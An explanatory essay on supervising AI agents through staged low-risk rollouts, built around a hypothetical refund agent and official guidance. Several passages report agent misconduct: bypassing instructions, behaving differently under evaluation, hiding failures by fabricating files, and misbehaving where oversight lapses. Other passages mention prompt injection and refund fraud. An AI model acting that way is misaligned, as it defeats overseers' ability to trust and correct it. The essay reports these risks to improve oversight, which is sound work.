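# How organisations learn to supervise AI agents through early low-risk deployments

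## What it means to start an AI agent on low-risk work

An AI agent is a system built on a language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, which are connections to other software such as a customer database, an email account or a payment system. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process internal paperwork. Because an agent can change things as well as write text, the common advice is to start with real work where a mistake does little damage and someone can undo it. Such a low-risk deployment should limit the harm while staff are still inexperienced. Its advocates also expect it to give staff the experience they will need when the agent receives powers that could do serious damage, though this expectation could prove false.

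The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), acknowledges that there is no settled definition of an agent. Most definitions include some independent planning, deciding and acting over multiple steps. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* requires that the model control the workflow, which excludes simple chatbots that use a language model without giving it that control. In an agent, the model picks a tool, receives the result and picks the next tool, repeating this until it judges the job complete or meets another stopping condition.

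Suppose a retailer receives several hundred refund requests a day. OpenAI lists refund approval among the tasks suitable for an agent, since it involves exceptions and judgement that fixed rules handle badly. A chatbot could explain the returns policy, but the retailer's agent can also look up the order, check the delivery date, weigh the complaint against the policy and pay the refund. The retailer introduces the agent in stages. At first the agent only drafts replies, and an employee edits them, sends them and pays any refund. Later the agent pays refunds of up to $50 itself and passes larger ones to an employee. Later still, the retailer raises the limit to $1,000.

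### What an agent can do and what it may do

The refund agent may use the same language model at all three stages. The stages differ in the agent's authority (what the organisation permits it to do without asking), not its capability (what it is able to do). The retailer can widen or narrow that authority in an afternoon by changing a setting.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that an agent's autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from its capability. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers let the agent operate without its user's involvement. The essay uses the example of an agent producing a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States, keeping the model, tools and task the same and changing only the user's role. The agent can wait for the user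 to plan each step, or it can plan, gather data and write the whole report alone. The essay also distinguishes autonomy from agency, the capacity to carry out intentions, which depends heavily on tools. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day with no one watching.

IMDA similarly distinguishes an agent's "action-space" (which systems it can reach, and whether it can only read them or also change them) from its autonomy. It gives "authority" as another name for the action-space alone. The broader sense of "authority", which also covers autonomy, is more useful to a company deciding what to permit, because the retailer has to decide both which systems the refund agent can access and when it must stop and ask.

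On that second matter IMDA describes four levels of human involvement:

- **Agent proposes, human operates.** A person reviews and approves every action. The refund agent that only drafts replies works at this level.
- **Agent and human collaborate.** They share the work. The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as any payment, and the person can pause it or take over at any moment.
- **Agent operates, human approves.** The agent asks only at critical steps or when something fails. One of IMDA's own examples is a payment above a predefined amount, which is the refund agent's position once it has a $50 limit.
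- **Agent operates, human observes.** The agent asks for nothing, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

The Knight Institute essay, which IMDA cites here, describes five roles for the user, one more than IMDA. The added role, "consultant", falls between collaborator and approver. A consultant gives direction and feedback but may be unable to take over the work directly. The essay's observer is also less involved than IMDA's, and can read activity logs but has no control except an emergency off-switch.

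These levels are coarse. Raising the refund limit from $50 to $1,000 lets the agent refund twenty times as much in a single payment, but the agent stays at the same level because an employee still approves refunds above the limit. A company that recorded only the level of involvement would miss the largest change in the rollout.

Calling autonomy a design decision also assumes that the agent will stay within the limits designed for it. The essay notes that an agent told to seek approval for consequential actions may not reliably recognise them. ASD's ACSC's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that Australia's cyber security centre wrote with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that agents may even bypass system-level instructions to reach their objectives. IMDA therefore prefers limits enforced by other software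 to limits written into the agent's instructions. If the retailer's payment system rejects any refund above $50 that lacks an employee's approval, the agent cannot issue one on its own, whereas it might disregard a written instruction not to exceed $50.

### Blast radius and reversibility

In *How to Manage the Risk of AI Agents*, Michael Domanic says that there is no universal rule for identifying low-risk work in a company, and proposes two variables for judging it. Blast radius is the most damage an agent's error could do. Reversibility is how easily the effect of an agent's action can be undone. Each can be high or low, which gives four combinations.

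Domanic, Head of AI at Section, would automate freely when an action could do little damage and is easy to reverse. An agent that summarises internal meetings qualifies, since the worst outcome is a few minutes of rework. If the potential damage is small but the action is hard to undo, he would let the agent run and watch it in order to learn; his example is an agent that logs data somewhere permanent. If the potential damage is large but the action is reversible, someone needs to watch the agent so they can reverse the action in time, as when an employee approves an agent's draft email before it reaches the customer. He requires human oversight when the damage could be large and permanent. Section uses AI to prepare the briefs it sends clients after a first call, which contain initial recommendations. Because the briefs go to executives, people review them heavily and often change them a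 good deal.

A company can't take back an email sent to a customer, but it can correct or discard a draft if an employee reviews it before it goes out. Reversibility therefore depends partly on the workflow, and a company can move a task into a safer category by adding a checkpoint. How much safer the task becomes depends on how alert the reviewer is. If the employee approves drafts without reading them, the process is irreversible even though the company believes it is reversible.

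Blast radius is also hard to estimate, because an agent can repeat an error. Suppose the refund agent pays 400 refunds a day and, after the retailer rewords its returns policy, starts to pay 5% of them wrongly. Those 20 wrong refunds cost at most $1,000 a day with a $50 limit, and at most $20,000 with a $1,000 limit. If the retailer takes three weeks to notice, the totals could reach $21,000 and $420,000. The blast radius therefore depends on how long the error runs as well as on the refund limit, and how long it runs depends on the people watching the agent.

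Other guidance lists more risk factors. OpenAI suggests rating each tool low, medium or high risk according to whether it can only read or also write, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. IMDA adds access to sensitive data and the field's tolerance for error, and notes that an action is harder to reverse when it triggers later obligations, such as a contract or a sale. It separately lists factors that make errors more likely, including a complex task, freedom to choose the steps, and exposure to untrusted outside data. Domanic's two variables don't cover the likelihood of error. This omission matters a great deal once errors are serious, but less when choosing a first deployment, because an agent that errs fairly often on harmless work gives its supervisors something to study.

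### The proposal

Domanic argues that a company should build many agents that can do only limited damage and whose actions are easy to reverse, to "make sure your early mistakes are cheap ones". He says the company develops the "organizational judgment" for harder work through these deployments. He does not define the phrase, but a workable definition is an organisation's shared ability to predict how an agent will behave, notice when it goes wrong and decide what it may be trusted with. The ability needs to be shared because if only one employee understands the refund agent, her knowledge is of limited use when she is away.

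The proposal contains three claims: mistakes on low-risk work do little harm, people who supervise the work learn from those mistakes, and what they learn still applies when the work is riskier. The first is true almost by definition, provided the company has classified the work correctly. The other two are empirical, and either could be false. The retailer's staff might stop reading the drafts after a month of good ones, which would be an example of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking). Or they might learn to spot the errors typical of $30 refunds for late parcels, but not encounter organised fraud until the limit reaches $1,000.

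Domanic offers the proposal as a consultant's advice, with no data and no comparison between companies that began with harmless work and companies that did not. The advice is plausible, and several bodies recommend something similar. IMDA recommends a gradual rollout, for instance to trained users and lower-risk internal systems first. The joint cyber guidance, which the American agency CISA (2026) co-wrote and announced on 1 May 2026, recommends "progressive deployment", in which access and autonomy grow in phases, to limit the initial risk until operators and users understand the agent's limitations. But their agreement is weak evidence that the advice works, particularly when none of them claims to have tested it.

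They also disagree about whether agents should move on to riskier work. Domanic tells companies not to stop at the easy work, because he expects agents to create the most value in complex, high-stakes workflows. ASD's ACSC says that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and wants controls that prevent an agent approved for such tasks from moving into riskier ones by itself. A retailer that followed this advice strictly would have to argue that a $1,000 refund is still low-risk before raising its agent's refund limit to that amount.

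### Why testing before launch does not settle the matter

Starting an agent on low-risk work, rather than giving it full authority based on test results, can reveal failures that the tests missed. IMDA wants agents tested before launch, repeatedly and across varied data, but treats the results as a baseline. Agents respond to live conditions that change, and some failures, especially where several agents interact, may appear only over time in realistic use.

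Part of the problem is that a short test will probably miss rare errors. Suppose the refund agent makes a particular error once in every 10,000 requests. A test of 500 requests has about a 5% chance of including the error at least once, while seven weeks of live work at 400 requests a day has about an 86% chance. The retailer could run a far larger test, but it would need thousands of realistic requests, including the strange ones that customers send and nobody in the office would think to invent.

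Tests of agents also have a weakness that tests of ordinary software mostly lack. According to ASD's ACSC, an agent may behave differently when it is being evaluated, so a good result may show only how the agent acts during a test. ASD's ACSC adds in the same guidance that agents can respond differently to prompts that appear identical, and that their unpredictability makes it difficult to assess security risks fully before deployment.

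Engineers can learn something about the refund agent by running it through sample requests, but this teaches nothing to the customer-service staff who will supervise it. The retailer still doesn't know whether those staff would notice a wrong refund on a busy Friday. Testing is still needed, because live work on $50 refunds may never produce the rare failure that would be ruinous at $1,000. A deliberate test can look for that failure without issuing real refunds.

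### Two separate things to learn

Early deployment can therefore teach a company both how reliable the agent is and how good the company is at supervising it, but the two are easy to confuse. Suppose that the refund agent drafts 1,000 replies and employees correct 20 of them. If the agent made 20 errors, it was right 98% of the time and its reviewers caught every error. If it made 100 errors, it was right 90% of the time and its reviewers let 80 bad replies go out to customers. A manager who looks only at the number of corrections would rate the agent as excellent in both cases.

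The agent's reliability and the staff's ability to supervise it also change for different reasons. A new version of the underlying model can change the agent's reliability overnight without changing the staff's skill, although some of what they know about the agent's habits may now be out of date. If the two most experienced reviewers resign, supervision gets worse but the agent's reliability stays the same. Supervision includes catching errors, but the retailer's staff should also be able to predict which requests the agent will get wrong, recognise when a run of odd refunds has a common cause, and judge whether the agent's record on small refunds is evidence of how it would handle large ones.

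Raising the limit increases the most that an error missed by reviewers can cost the retailer, from $50 to $1,000. Before raising it, the retailer needs to estimate how many errors its reviewers miss. It cannot get that estimate from the agent's success rate or from the number of corrections the reviewers made.

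## Theory: when experience produces good judgement

A retailer that raises its agent's refund limit from $50 to $1,000 because a year at $50 went well is relying on an argument with four premises:

1. The agent's behaviour is regular enough for people to learn.
2. People find out when the agent has made an error.
3. The company keeps the lessons when staff leave.
4. The lessons still hold when the stakes are higher.

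The argument depends on all of these premises. If the reviewers learn a lot and then resign, the company loses what they learned. If they stay but their knowledge applies only to small refunds, the good year is no reason to raise the limit. Psychologists and organisation theorists have studied versions of these premises for decades, among firefighters, nurses, airlines and NASA engineers. Very little of that work involves AI agents, so a company can learn from it which premises to worry about, but not how often they fail in practice.

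### Learning an agent's habits

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when a professional's intuition deserves trust. The two psychologists expected to disagree. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options, while Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuition failed. As a young man, Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could predict how each would do. He still felt sure after results from the training school showed that the assessments had negligible value.

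Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein ended up agreeing on most points, including Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition: a person notices a cue, which brings back a memory containing the answer. Recognition becomes a skill only when the environment offers valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to what happens next, and people get prolonged practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care work under such conditions, and some could detect a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive. Experts who make long-term political forecasts lack these conditions, and Philip Tetlock found that they did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

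A refund agent probably falls somewhere between these cases. Its errors need not be perfectly predictable for reviewers to learn the pattern, since Kahneman and Klein count even poker as a high-validity environment, where skill improves the odds but doesn't guarantee any single hand. Suppose the agent handles 400 requests a day, 2% of them for orders that arrived in two parcels, and it gets 12% of these split orders wrong and 1% of all other requests. Reviewers would see eight split orders a day, with about one error among them, and would probably notice the pattern within weeks. If the agent got only 2% of split orders wrong, reviewers would see such an error about every six days, among some four other errors a day, and nobody would notice the pattern without counting. A spreadsheet that counted errors by type of order might reveal it after some months. Kahneman and Klein likewise argue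 that where cues are weak, statistical analysis is more likely than a person to find them.

Sometimes there may be no cue. If an agent responds differently to prompts that look the same, a reviewer can learn how often it errs but not when to expect an error.

Other cues mislead reviewers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which people took a chatbot's fluent style, or just the presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Experienced software developers who supervised coding agents assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. The quality of the prose is the first thing a reviewer sees, but it is almost useless as a cue, because a language model can write a courteous, well-organised reply whether or not the customer is entitled to the refund.

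The retailer therefore cannot establish whether reviewers judge the agent well by asking them if they feel they know it. Kahneman and Klein found no subjective marker that separates correct intuitions from faulty ones. Confidence often reflects how well a person's information fits together, so a reviewer who has formed a simple picture of the agent from weak evidence may be very confident.

### Finding out about errors

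Feedback on refunds is one-sided. A customer whom the agent wrongly refuses will usually complain, but one whom it wrongly pays has an incentive to keep quiet. Reviewers who learn from complaints will conclude that the agent is too strict. They may then loosen its instructions, which reduces complaints and seems to confirm their conclusion, while overpayments grow. Kahneman and Klein use Robin Hogarth's term "wicked" for environments in which people learn wrong intuitions from experience. Their example is an early twentieth-century physician who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so infected them.

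Low stakes may make this problem worse because they limit the harm from early errors and so give people less reason to look for them. An accountant might query a mistaken payment of $1,000, but few would investigate one of $30.

Sitkin's *Learning Through Failure: The Strategy of Small Losses* (1992) makes the classic case for learning from minor failures. Such failures are attractive because an employee who wrongly approved a $40 refund has little reason to hide it, and the company can afford the loss. But Sitkin did not regard every small failure as useful. The management scholar Rita McGrath lists his criteria for an intelligent one. The people involved planned the attempt carefully, so that they know why it failed, and could not have known the outcome beforehand. The failure is modest in scale, they interpret the outcome soon afterwards, and something about the lesson is familiar.

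A $50 limit meets only the scale requirement. To meet the planning requirement, the retailer would have to write down what it expects the agent to do with, say, late parcels, so that departures are easy to notice. To meet the speed requirement, someone would have to examine each week's errors that same week. Even then, the retailer might not learn from them. Research on how individuals learn from their own failures has produced "starkly contrasting findings", according to Carnegie Mellon University, where Sunkee Lee studies the subject. This is probably because failure triggers some processes that help learning and others that prevent it, and which prevail depends on the conditions.

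Good agents are also harder to learn to supervise, because they make few errors for supervisors to study. Flight Safety Foundation (2022) describes commercial aviation as "becoming victims of our success" because an industry that learns mainly from accidents learns less as they become rarer. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how organisations learn from events too rare to analyse statistically. The Flight Safety Foundation draws one remedy from this work, which is for investigators to treat a single event as a detailed story instead of a single data point.

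If the refund agent pays one customer twice, for instance, a tally records one $40 error. An investigator who reconstructs the case might find that the customer wrote by email and again by chat, that the payment system took ten minutes to show the first refund, that the agent's trace (the machine record of its steps) did not link the two conversations, and that a reviewer noticed but did not know whom to tell. The retailer then has four things to fix. However, a vivid account of an error may be wrong, and March and colleagues accept that such methods do not guarantee valid knowledge, or even agreement about what happened.

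### Keeping the lessons when people leave

When a reviewer who knows that the agent mishandles split orders resigns, the retailer loses that knowledge unless it has stored it elsewhere. Levitt and March (1988) describe organisations as learning by encoding inferences from history into routines, which they define broadly to include forms, rules, procedures, technologies and shared beliefs. The retailer could set its payment system to hold every refund on a split order until an employee approves it. New employees would then benefit from the lesson without having seen the errors that prompted it.

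Some knowledge is harder to store because the people who have it cannot put it into words. The neonatal nurses could not at first explain how they recognised an infection. Researchers asked them about particular incidents and identified a range of cues, some of them new to the medical literature. A later project turned the cues into a training programme for new nurses. A company could interview its best reviewers in the same way, ideally before they leave.

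Organisations can still lose the lessons they have stored. Cooke (2003), in *Learning from Incidents*, discusses the safety expert Trevor Kletz's complaint that organisations have no memory and accidents recur. The best-documented example is NASA, which lost the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Vaughan, a sociologist who worked on the staff of the board that investigated the Columbia disaster, compares the two in *System Effects*. After Challenger, NASA set up data systems to track every anomaly and hired more safety staff. Budget cuts then reduced the safety staff again, and a run of successful flights made the cuts look reasonable. Vaughan thinks it is impossible to know how much ordinary forgetting contributed.

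A company can also build the wrong lesson into its routines. Vaughan describes newcomers who object to a risky practice, then go along with it once colleagues explain the reasoning and tell them that this is how things work here. Without this instruction, they might have objected for longer. Keeping staff and routines helps only if what the staff believe is true.

### How a clean run lowers vigilance

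Experience can make people worse at supervising, not just fail to teach them. This is most likely during a long period without visible trouble.

Suppose a reviewer reads 400 drafts a day, at a minute each. In the first month the agent makes four errors a day, so she encounters one for every 100 minutes of reading, and careful reading is clearly worthwhile. The retailer then fixes the most common faults, and the rate falls to one error in 1,000 drafts. She now reads for nearly 17 hours, or two and a half working days, between errors. People tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, so she may be catching a smaller proportion of the errors than before.

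One busy afternoon, she skims. She hears of no problems, either because the drafts were correct or because overpaid customers said nothing. She cannot tell which, and skimming feels safer the next time. She makes fewer corrections, and her manager takes this as proof that the agent has improved and gives her 600 drafts a day. When the retailer rewrites its returns policy in the autumn and the agent starts to misapply it, she is approving drafts at a glance.

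Each person in this story behaves fairly sensibly. If the agent really has improved, the reviewer should spend less time on it. Her mistake is to treat seeing no problems as evidence of improvement, when she would also see none if she had stopped paying attention.

Research supports several of the steps. Kahneman and Klein cite work by Linda Skitka and colleagues on automation bias, in which human operators became more passive and less vigilant once algorithms were in charge. Mitchell and colleagues also describe complacency, in which people monitor a system less closely, and "approval fatigue", in which users who must approve many requests in a row stop attending to what they approve. Experiments are needed to measure how large these effects are when people review agents.

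Researchers who study near misses have examined how people go from "nothing happened" to "this is safe". Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions ended in success, a near miss or failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from the rating after a failure. In further studies, people who knew of a near miss chose riskier options than people who did not.

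Seeing a hazard pass without harm gives a person slightly more evidence that it is harmless, which justifies a lower estimate of the danger. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that this did not explain why some participants were bolder. Those participants felt less at risk without necessarily lowering the probability they assigned to failure. By analogy, a reviewer could sincerely tell her manager that one draft in 1,000 is still wrong, yet read the drafts faster. The participants were making judgements and choices in a study, though, and had not supervised the same system for months.

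The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) uses "near miss" only for good outcomes that depended on chance, and excludes crises that someone averted by a last-minute effort. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, a piece for workplace-safety professionals, explains the researchers' distinction between a "resilient" near miss, in which people believe their precautions worked, and a "vulnerable" one, in which they believe they were lucky. The same event can look like either. If an agent pays a refund twice and the customer returns the extra money, staff may congratulate themselves on a good outcome or realise that the next customer might keep it.

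Low-risk work gives staff little encouragement to treat a near miss as a warning. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, a study co-written by Peter Madsen found that people at NASA recognised more near misses when leaders stressed the significance of a project, and when they stressed safety over goals such as efficiency. The study was not about harmless work, but a manager who introduces an agent as a harmless experiment is doing the opposite of what helped at NASA, and her staff may dismiss a $40 error that would have been a serious warning at $1,000.

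Madsen also worked on a study of airlines between 1990 and 2007, which Georgetown University reported. It found that airlines learned from a near miss when it fell into a recognised category that had already caused accidents. This is another handicap for a company new to agents, which in its first month has no such categories or accidents. It might use the categories and accident records of firms that started earlier, but if it waits to build up its own, it will probably overlook the early warnings that a low-risk deployment is supposed to provide.

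Whole organisations can drift in the same way as individuals. In both shuttle disasters, the fatal fault had been familiar for years. Hot gas eroded the rubber seals in Challenger's booster rockets, and foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank. Engineers and managers repeatedly redefined an unexpected fault as acceptable, which Vaughan calls the normalisation of deviance. She identifies several patterns of information that helped them do so, and each has a counterpart in the retailer's office.

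Some signals were mixed. A flight with little or no damage would follow one with damage, and the engineers would conclude that they had solved the problem. If the refund agent makes duplicate payments at random about once every ten days, the staff will see a clear fortnight roughly a quarter of the time, even if their changes to its instructions had no effect. Other signals were weak because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Staff might see a refund sent to the wrong one of two customers with the same name in that way. Other signals became routine. Erosion happened so often that engineers came to regard it as a sign that the shuttle was performing as predicted. Reviewers who see the agent overpay by a dollar every day may likewise stop calling it an error.

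NASA's case raises doubts about the proposal to start small, because NASA had almost everything the proposal asks for, including skilled people, frequent experience and formal reviews. Vaughan says that everyone there knew about both faults, but people drew the wrong lesson from them, partly under pressure to keep to a launch schedule. This evidence comes from two catastrophes that investigators examined in hindsight, however. Vaughan notes that hindsight leaves out the mistakes that NASA's reforms prevented, and people rarely write about organisations that were right to tolerate a small fault for years.

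### Whether supervision wears out the supervisor

Mitchell and colleagues make the most direct case against relying on experience, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. In their account, the more an automated system can do, the less its human operator practises the work, and the more the operator loses skill and awareness of what is going on. This leaves the operator less prepared for the rare moments when the system needs help, which are the cases that demand practice.

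In the retailer's office, this means that employees who spend a year reviewing drafts get practice at approving refunds, which is a different skill from deciding them. An employee who handled refunds by hand for five years can probably rely on what she knows for a while. An employee hired after the agent arrived may never have worked out a difficult refund from scratch. Mitchell and colleagues worry most about such people, who may never learn enough to disagree with the agent.

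The paper also describes a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using human approval. A tired reviewer approves whatever is easy to skim, so a system optimised for approval may come to produce confident, simplified summaries, which make the next reviewer less careful. The loop may be weak for a retailer that only rents a model, but it becomes stronger if the retailer uses its own approval records to adjust the agent.

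This is a position paper, and its evidence is uneven. It cites software developers' complaints about how dull supervision has become, studies of over-reliance on chatbots, and small-scale studies of lost skills, one of which found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of this measures a team's ability to supervise an agent before and after a year of doing so. The paper also responds to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. It argues that a user only has to evaluate a search result, but has to authorise an agent's actions while following a plan of many steps. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

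They would keep human supervision, but recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without the agent, rotate between duties, take enforced breaks and record their own view before seeing the agent's. They concede that people may dislike some of these measures, because users in early studies tended to prefer systems that did less to discourage over-reliance.

If both they and Kahneman and Klein are right, a longer trial is not always better. Reviewers learn most when errors are frequent and someone explains them promptly, which is usually near the start. Their skill and attention decline later, when errors are scarce. A retailer that keeps its agent limited to $50 for two years as a precaution might end up with a long record and a team that has become less able to interpret it.

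### From $50 to $1,000

The premise that lessons carry over to higher stakes is the weakest of the four. Even people who have learned their job well may know less than they think about a neighbouring one. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it the rule among professionals. Their examples include auditors, who may be expert with "hard" data such as accounts receivable but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. This example comes from a personal communication from another researcher, but the retailer faces almost the same gap. Its reviewers have learned about late parcels and now have to detect people trying to deceive them.

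Klein and Kahneman differ in emphasis on how dangerous the gap is. Klein stresses that true experts recognise an abnormal case and slow down, while Kahneman stresses that professionals can apply real knowledge to the wrong task without noticing. They agree that people who work with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error tend to know where their competence ends. Reviewers of small refunds get unclear feedback and face almost no consequences, so they are more like the professionals Kahneman describes.

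Even an expert cannot learn from errors that have not happened yet. In *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, Mossel and Ohannessian (2019) considered the probability that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before. They proved that no method can learn this probability to within a given percentage of its true value without assumptions about how the probabilities are distributed. After a year of refunds, the retailer may reasonably believe that new kinds of error are rare. But it may still have no sound way to tell whether one will occur in every 20,000 requests or every 200,000, a tenfold difference in expected losses.

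The retailer's position is worse than the theorem implies. Mossel and Ohannessian assume that past and future observations come from the same source, but a higher limit brings in different requests. Customers will ask about televisions and furniture as well as shirts, and the agent will attract a different class of fraudster. Someone who spends a week finding a form of words that persuades the agent to pay an undeserved refund earns $50 per use at the first limit and up to $1,000 at the second. Some criminals would bother at $50, particularly if they could repeat the trick hundreds of times, but others would wait for the higher limit. A year without organised fraud at $50 is therefore poor evidence about the risk at $1,000, because the low limit may have kept fraudsters away.

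A model update can also break the stable link between cues and outcomes that reviewers' skill depends on. If a retailer installs a new model in the same week that it raises the limit, it is applying what it learned about one agent to another. It would do better to run the new model at the $50 limit for a while, though this means its reviewers never quite finish learning.

An agent may also behave differently under evaluation, as the joint cyber guidance warned. Low-risk deployment has an advantage over laboratory testing here, because the customers and the money are real and the agent has less reason to treat the work as a test. But a company that widens an agent's authority normally reviews a smaller share of its actions. Mitchell and colleagues cite work in which agents concealed failures by fabricating files or substituting other sources for ones they could not reach. They raise the risk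 that an agent able to predict which actions its overseer won't inspect could limit its bad behaviour to those actions. A refund agent may never do this, but if it did, a clean record under full review would not show how it would behave when fewer of its actions were reviewed.

Defenders of starting small can fairly answer part of this objection by pointing out that many of the things a company learns at $50 are facts about the company itself. The double refund showed that the trace did not link two conversations with the same customer, and the trace will have the same gap at $1,000. An instruction to "refund reasonable complaints about delivery" is as vague for a sofa as for a shirt. A reviewer who raises an alarm on Saturday and gets no answer until Monday will wait just as long when the sums are larger, unless someone changes the rota. These lessons still apply when organised criminals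 appear or the model is updated, and it is much cheaper to learn them from a $40 mistake than from a larger one.

Klein's point about anomalies also means that the reviewers' ordinary experience has some value at the higher limit. A reviewer who has read thousands of genuine complaints about late parcels knows what one looks like, and may sense that a request for $900 is wrong before she can say why. This only helps if she reads the request properly and has somewhere to send it.

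Staff have to imagine the failures that small refunds cannot reveal. Kahneman and Klein both endorse Klein's "premortem", in which a team that has settled on a plan imagines that it has ended in disaster. Each member takes two minutes to write down why, and the facilitator collects the reasons, starting with the leader's. The retailer's reviewers could do this before anyone changes the limit. They would imagine that, six months from now, the agent has paid large sums to people who never bought anything, and that an employee approved every refund.

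## Named owners, escalation paths and review logs: what the guidance asks for

To learn from an agent's errors, a company needs its reviewers to find out about them and someone to turn each lesson into a rule. Companies try to make both happen with three management practices. Each agent has a named owner, who is accountable for what it does. An escalation path sets out which cases the agent hands over, who receives them and how fast, and who may stop the agent. A review log is the reviewers' own record of what they checked, what they found and what the company changed as a result.

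Most of the detail comes from two official documents. IMDA published its framework in January 2026 and revised it in May, after more than 60 companies had commented. The revision added case studies and new measures against automation bias. ASD's ACSC and its five partner agencies issued their guidance the same month. Both documents record what experts and companies regard as good practice. Neither compares companies that follow the advice with those that don't, so they don't show that the practices work. The field is still unsettled. IMDA calls its framework a living document and asks for suggestions, and the six agencies describe the relevant standards as immature.

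### Choosing the work and widening it in stages

IMDA assesses a proposed use of an agent by how bad an error would be and how likely one is. The factors it listed already included reversibility and the difficulty of the task. The May revision added the complexity of the whole system and whether an outside supplier provides or runs the agent. Access to outside systems affects both the severity and the likelihood of an error, since an agent can leak data and take in hostile instructions.

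By these measures, the refund agent is riskier than its $50 limit suggests. It reads messages from strangers, which can contain text that the agent mistakes for instructions. It can also see customers' addresses and order histories. If the retailer rents the agent, it may be unable to see how the agent works or when the supplier changes it. But IMDA gives no weights or cut-off scores, so two managers could apply the list to the same agent and disagree about its risk. The list is more useful for checking that nothing has been forgotten.

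Some tasks don't need an agent. For example, an ordinary program can issue a refund once a courier has recorded a parcel as lost. IMDA notes that fixed workflows serve some purposes better than agents do, and ASD's ACSC suggests that a company also consider dropping a low-value process.

When a company introduces an agent, IMDA recommends controlling the rollout by who uses it, which tools it has and which systems it can reach. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, limited all three when it introduced coding assistants. The retailer could begin with its four most experienced employees, let the agent look up orders but not make payments, and cover only clothing, leaving payments and goods from outside sellers for later. It would be better to change one of these at a time, because if the retailer adds new staff and a new product line in the same week and errors double, it won't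 know which change was responsible.

ASD's ACSC proposes using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand an agent's access and autonomy and when to withdraw them. A company can expand them and still follow the agency's advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks. For example, the refund agent can progress from drafting replies about $30 parcels to paying those refunds itself, and the task remains low-risk. Until security practices and standards mature, the agencies do not endorse using that progress as a path to dangerous work. They still set out safeguards for high-stakes actions, including joint approval by several agents and a person, presumably because they expect some organisations to go further than they advise.

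### How one company sorted its tickets

Dayos, a Singapore company that sells automation software, gave IMDA a worked example of sorting tasks by risk. Dayos replaced its own IT help-desk system with an agent built on its product, Hero. Before launch, it scored every type of ticket on three questions: how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The first two are close to Domanic's two variables. The third is a useful addition because an approval step gives no protection if nobody has time to carry it out.

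| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Propose a solution to the employee who asked, and adjust it until the ticket closes | A designated reviewer audits a cross-section biweekly |
| 2 | 30% | Updates to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnose the fault and write up a proposed fix | An engineer approves the fix before the agent carries it out |
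| 3 | 10% | Software releases, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing | People do the work |

If an employee cannot log in, the agent reads the ticket, proposes a password reset and carries it out once the employee confirms. No engineer sees the case unless the audit selects it. If a payroll export fails, the agent checks the logs, queries the connected systems, identifies a probable cause and waits for an engineer to approve its fix. A request to change who can authorise payments goes straight to a person.

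One weak point in the scheme is that the agent appears to decide what type a new ticket is, although Dayos's staff decided which types belong in which tier. An "access request" in tier 1 may look much like a "permission modification" in tier 3. If the agent mistakes the second for the first, a ticket that most needs a human check won't get one. ASD's ACSC says that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval.

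The other weak point is the claim that errors in tier 1 do no lasting damage. Staff can reverse a password reset in seconds. But an impostor who requested one would confirm the agent's proposal, and he would still have any information he read before staff reversed it.

The tiers also affect what the company's engineers learn. In tier 2, an engineer reads the agent's diagnosis, approves a fix and soon sees whether it worked. This is close to the prompt feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skill. In tier 1, which covers the safest work, no engineer is involved, so engineers can learn only from the audit. Dayos's engineers may therefore learn more from the moderately risky tickets than from the harmless ones. A company that wants to train its supervisors on harmless work has to review more of it than the risk alone would justify.

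Dayos reports that it retired the old system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees, and it repeats both figures in a press release carried by CIO Dive (2026). The figures are evidence of speed and savings, but they come from a company that sells the product. The case study gives no error rate or audit findings, so it offers no evidence that the reviewer catches the agent's mistakes.

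### Who answers for the agent

IMDA illustrates how a company might divide duties among four groups:

- Leaders decide what agents may do, which data they may reach and how escalation works.
- Product teams design, test and monitor the agent, plan its rollout and teach people to use it.
- Security teams set the basic protections and attack the agent to find its weaknesses.
- Users attend training, follow the rules and report problems promptly.

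The list covers most of the work, but none of the four groups is clearly responsible for the refunds that a given agent pays. The accountancy firm PwC Singapore filled this gap when it built an agent system to draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" is accountable for how the firm uses the system and for making sure people oversee it. A risk team advises on controls, another team builds and monitors the system, and specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it.

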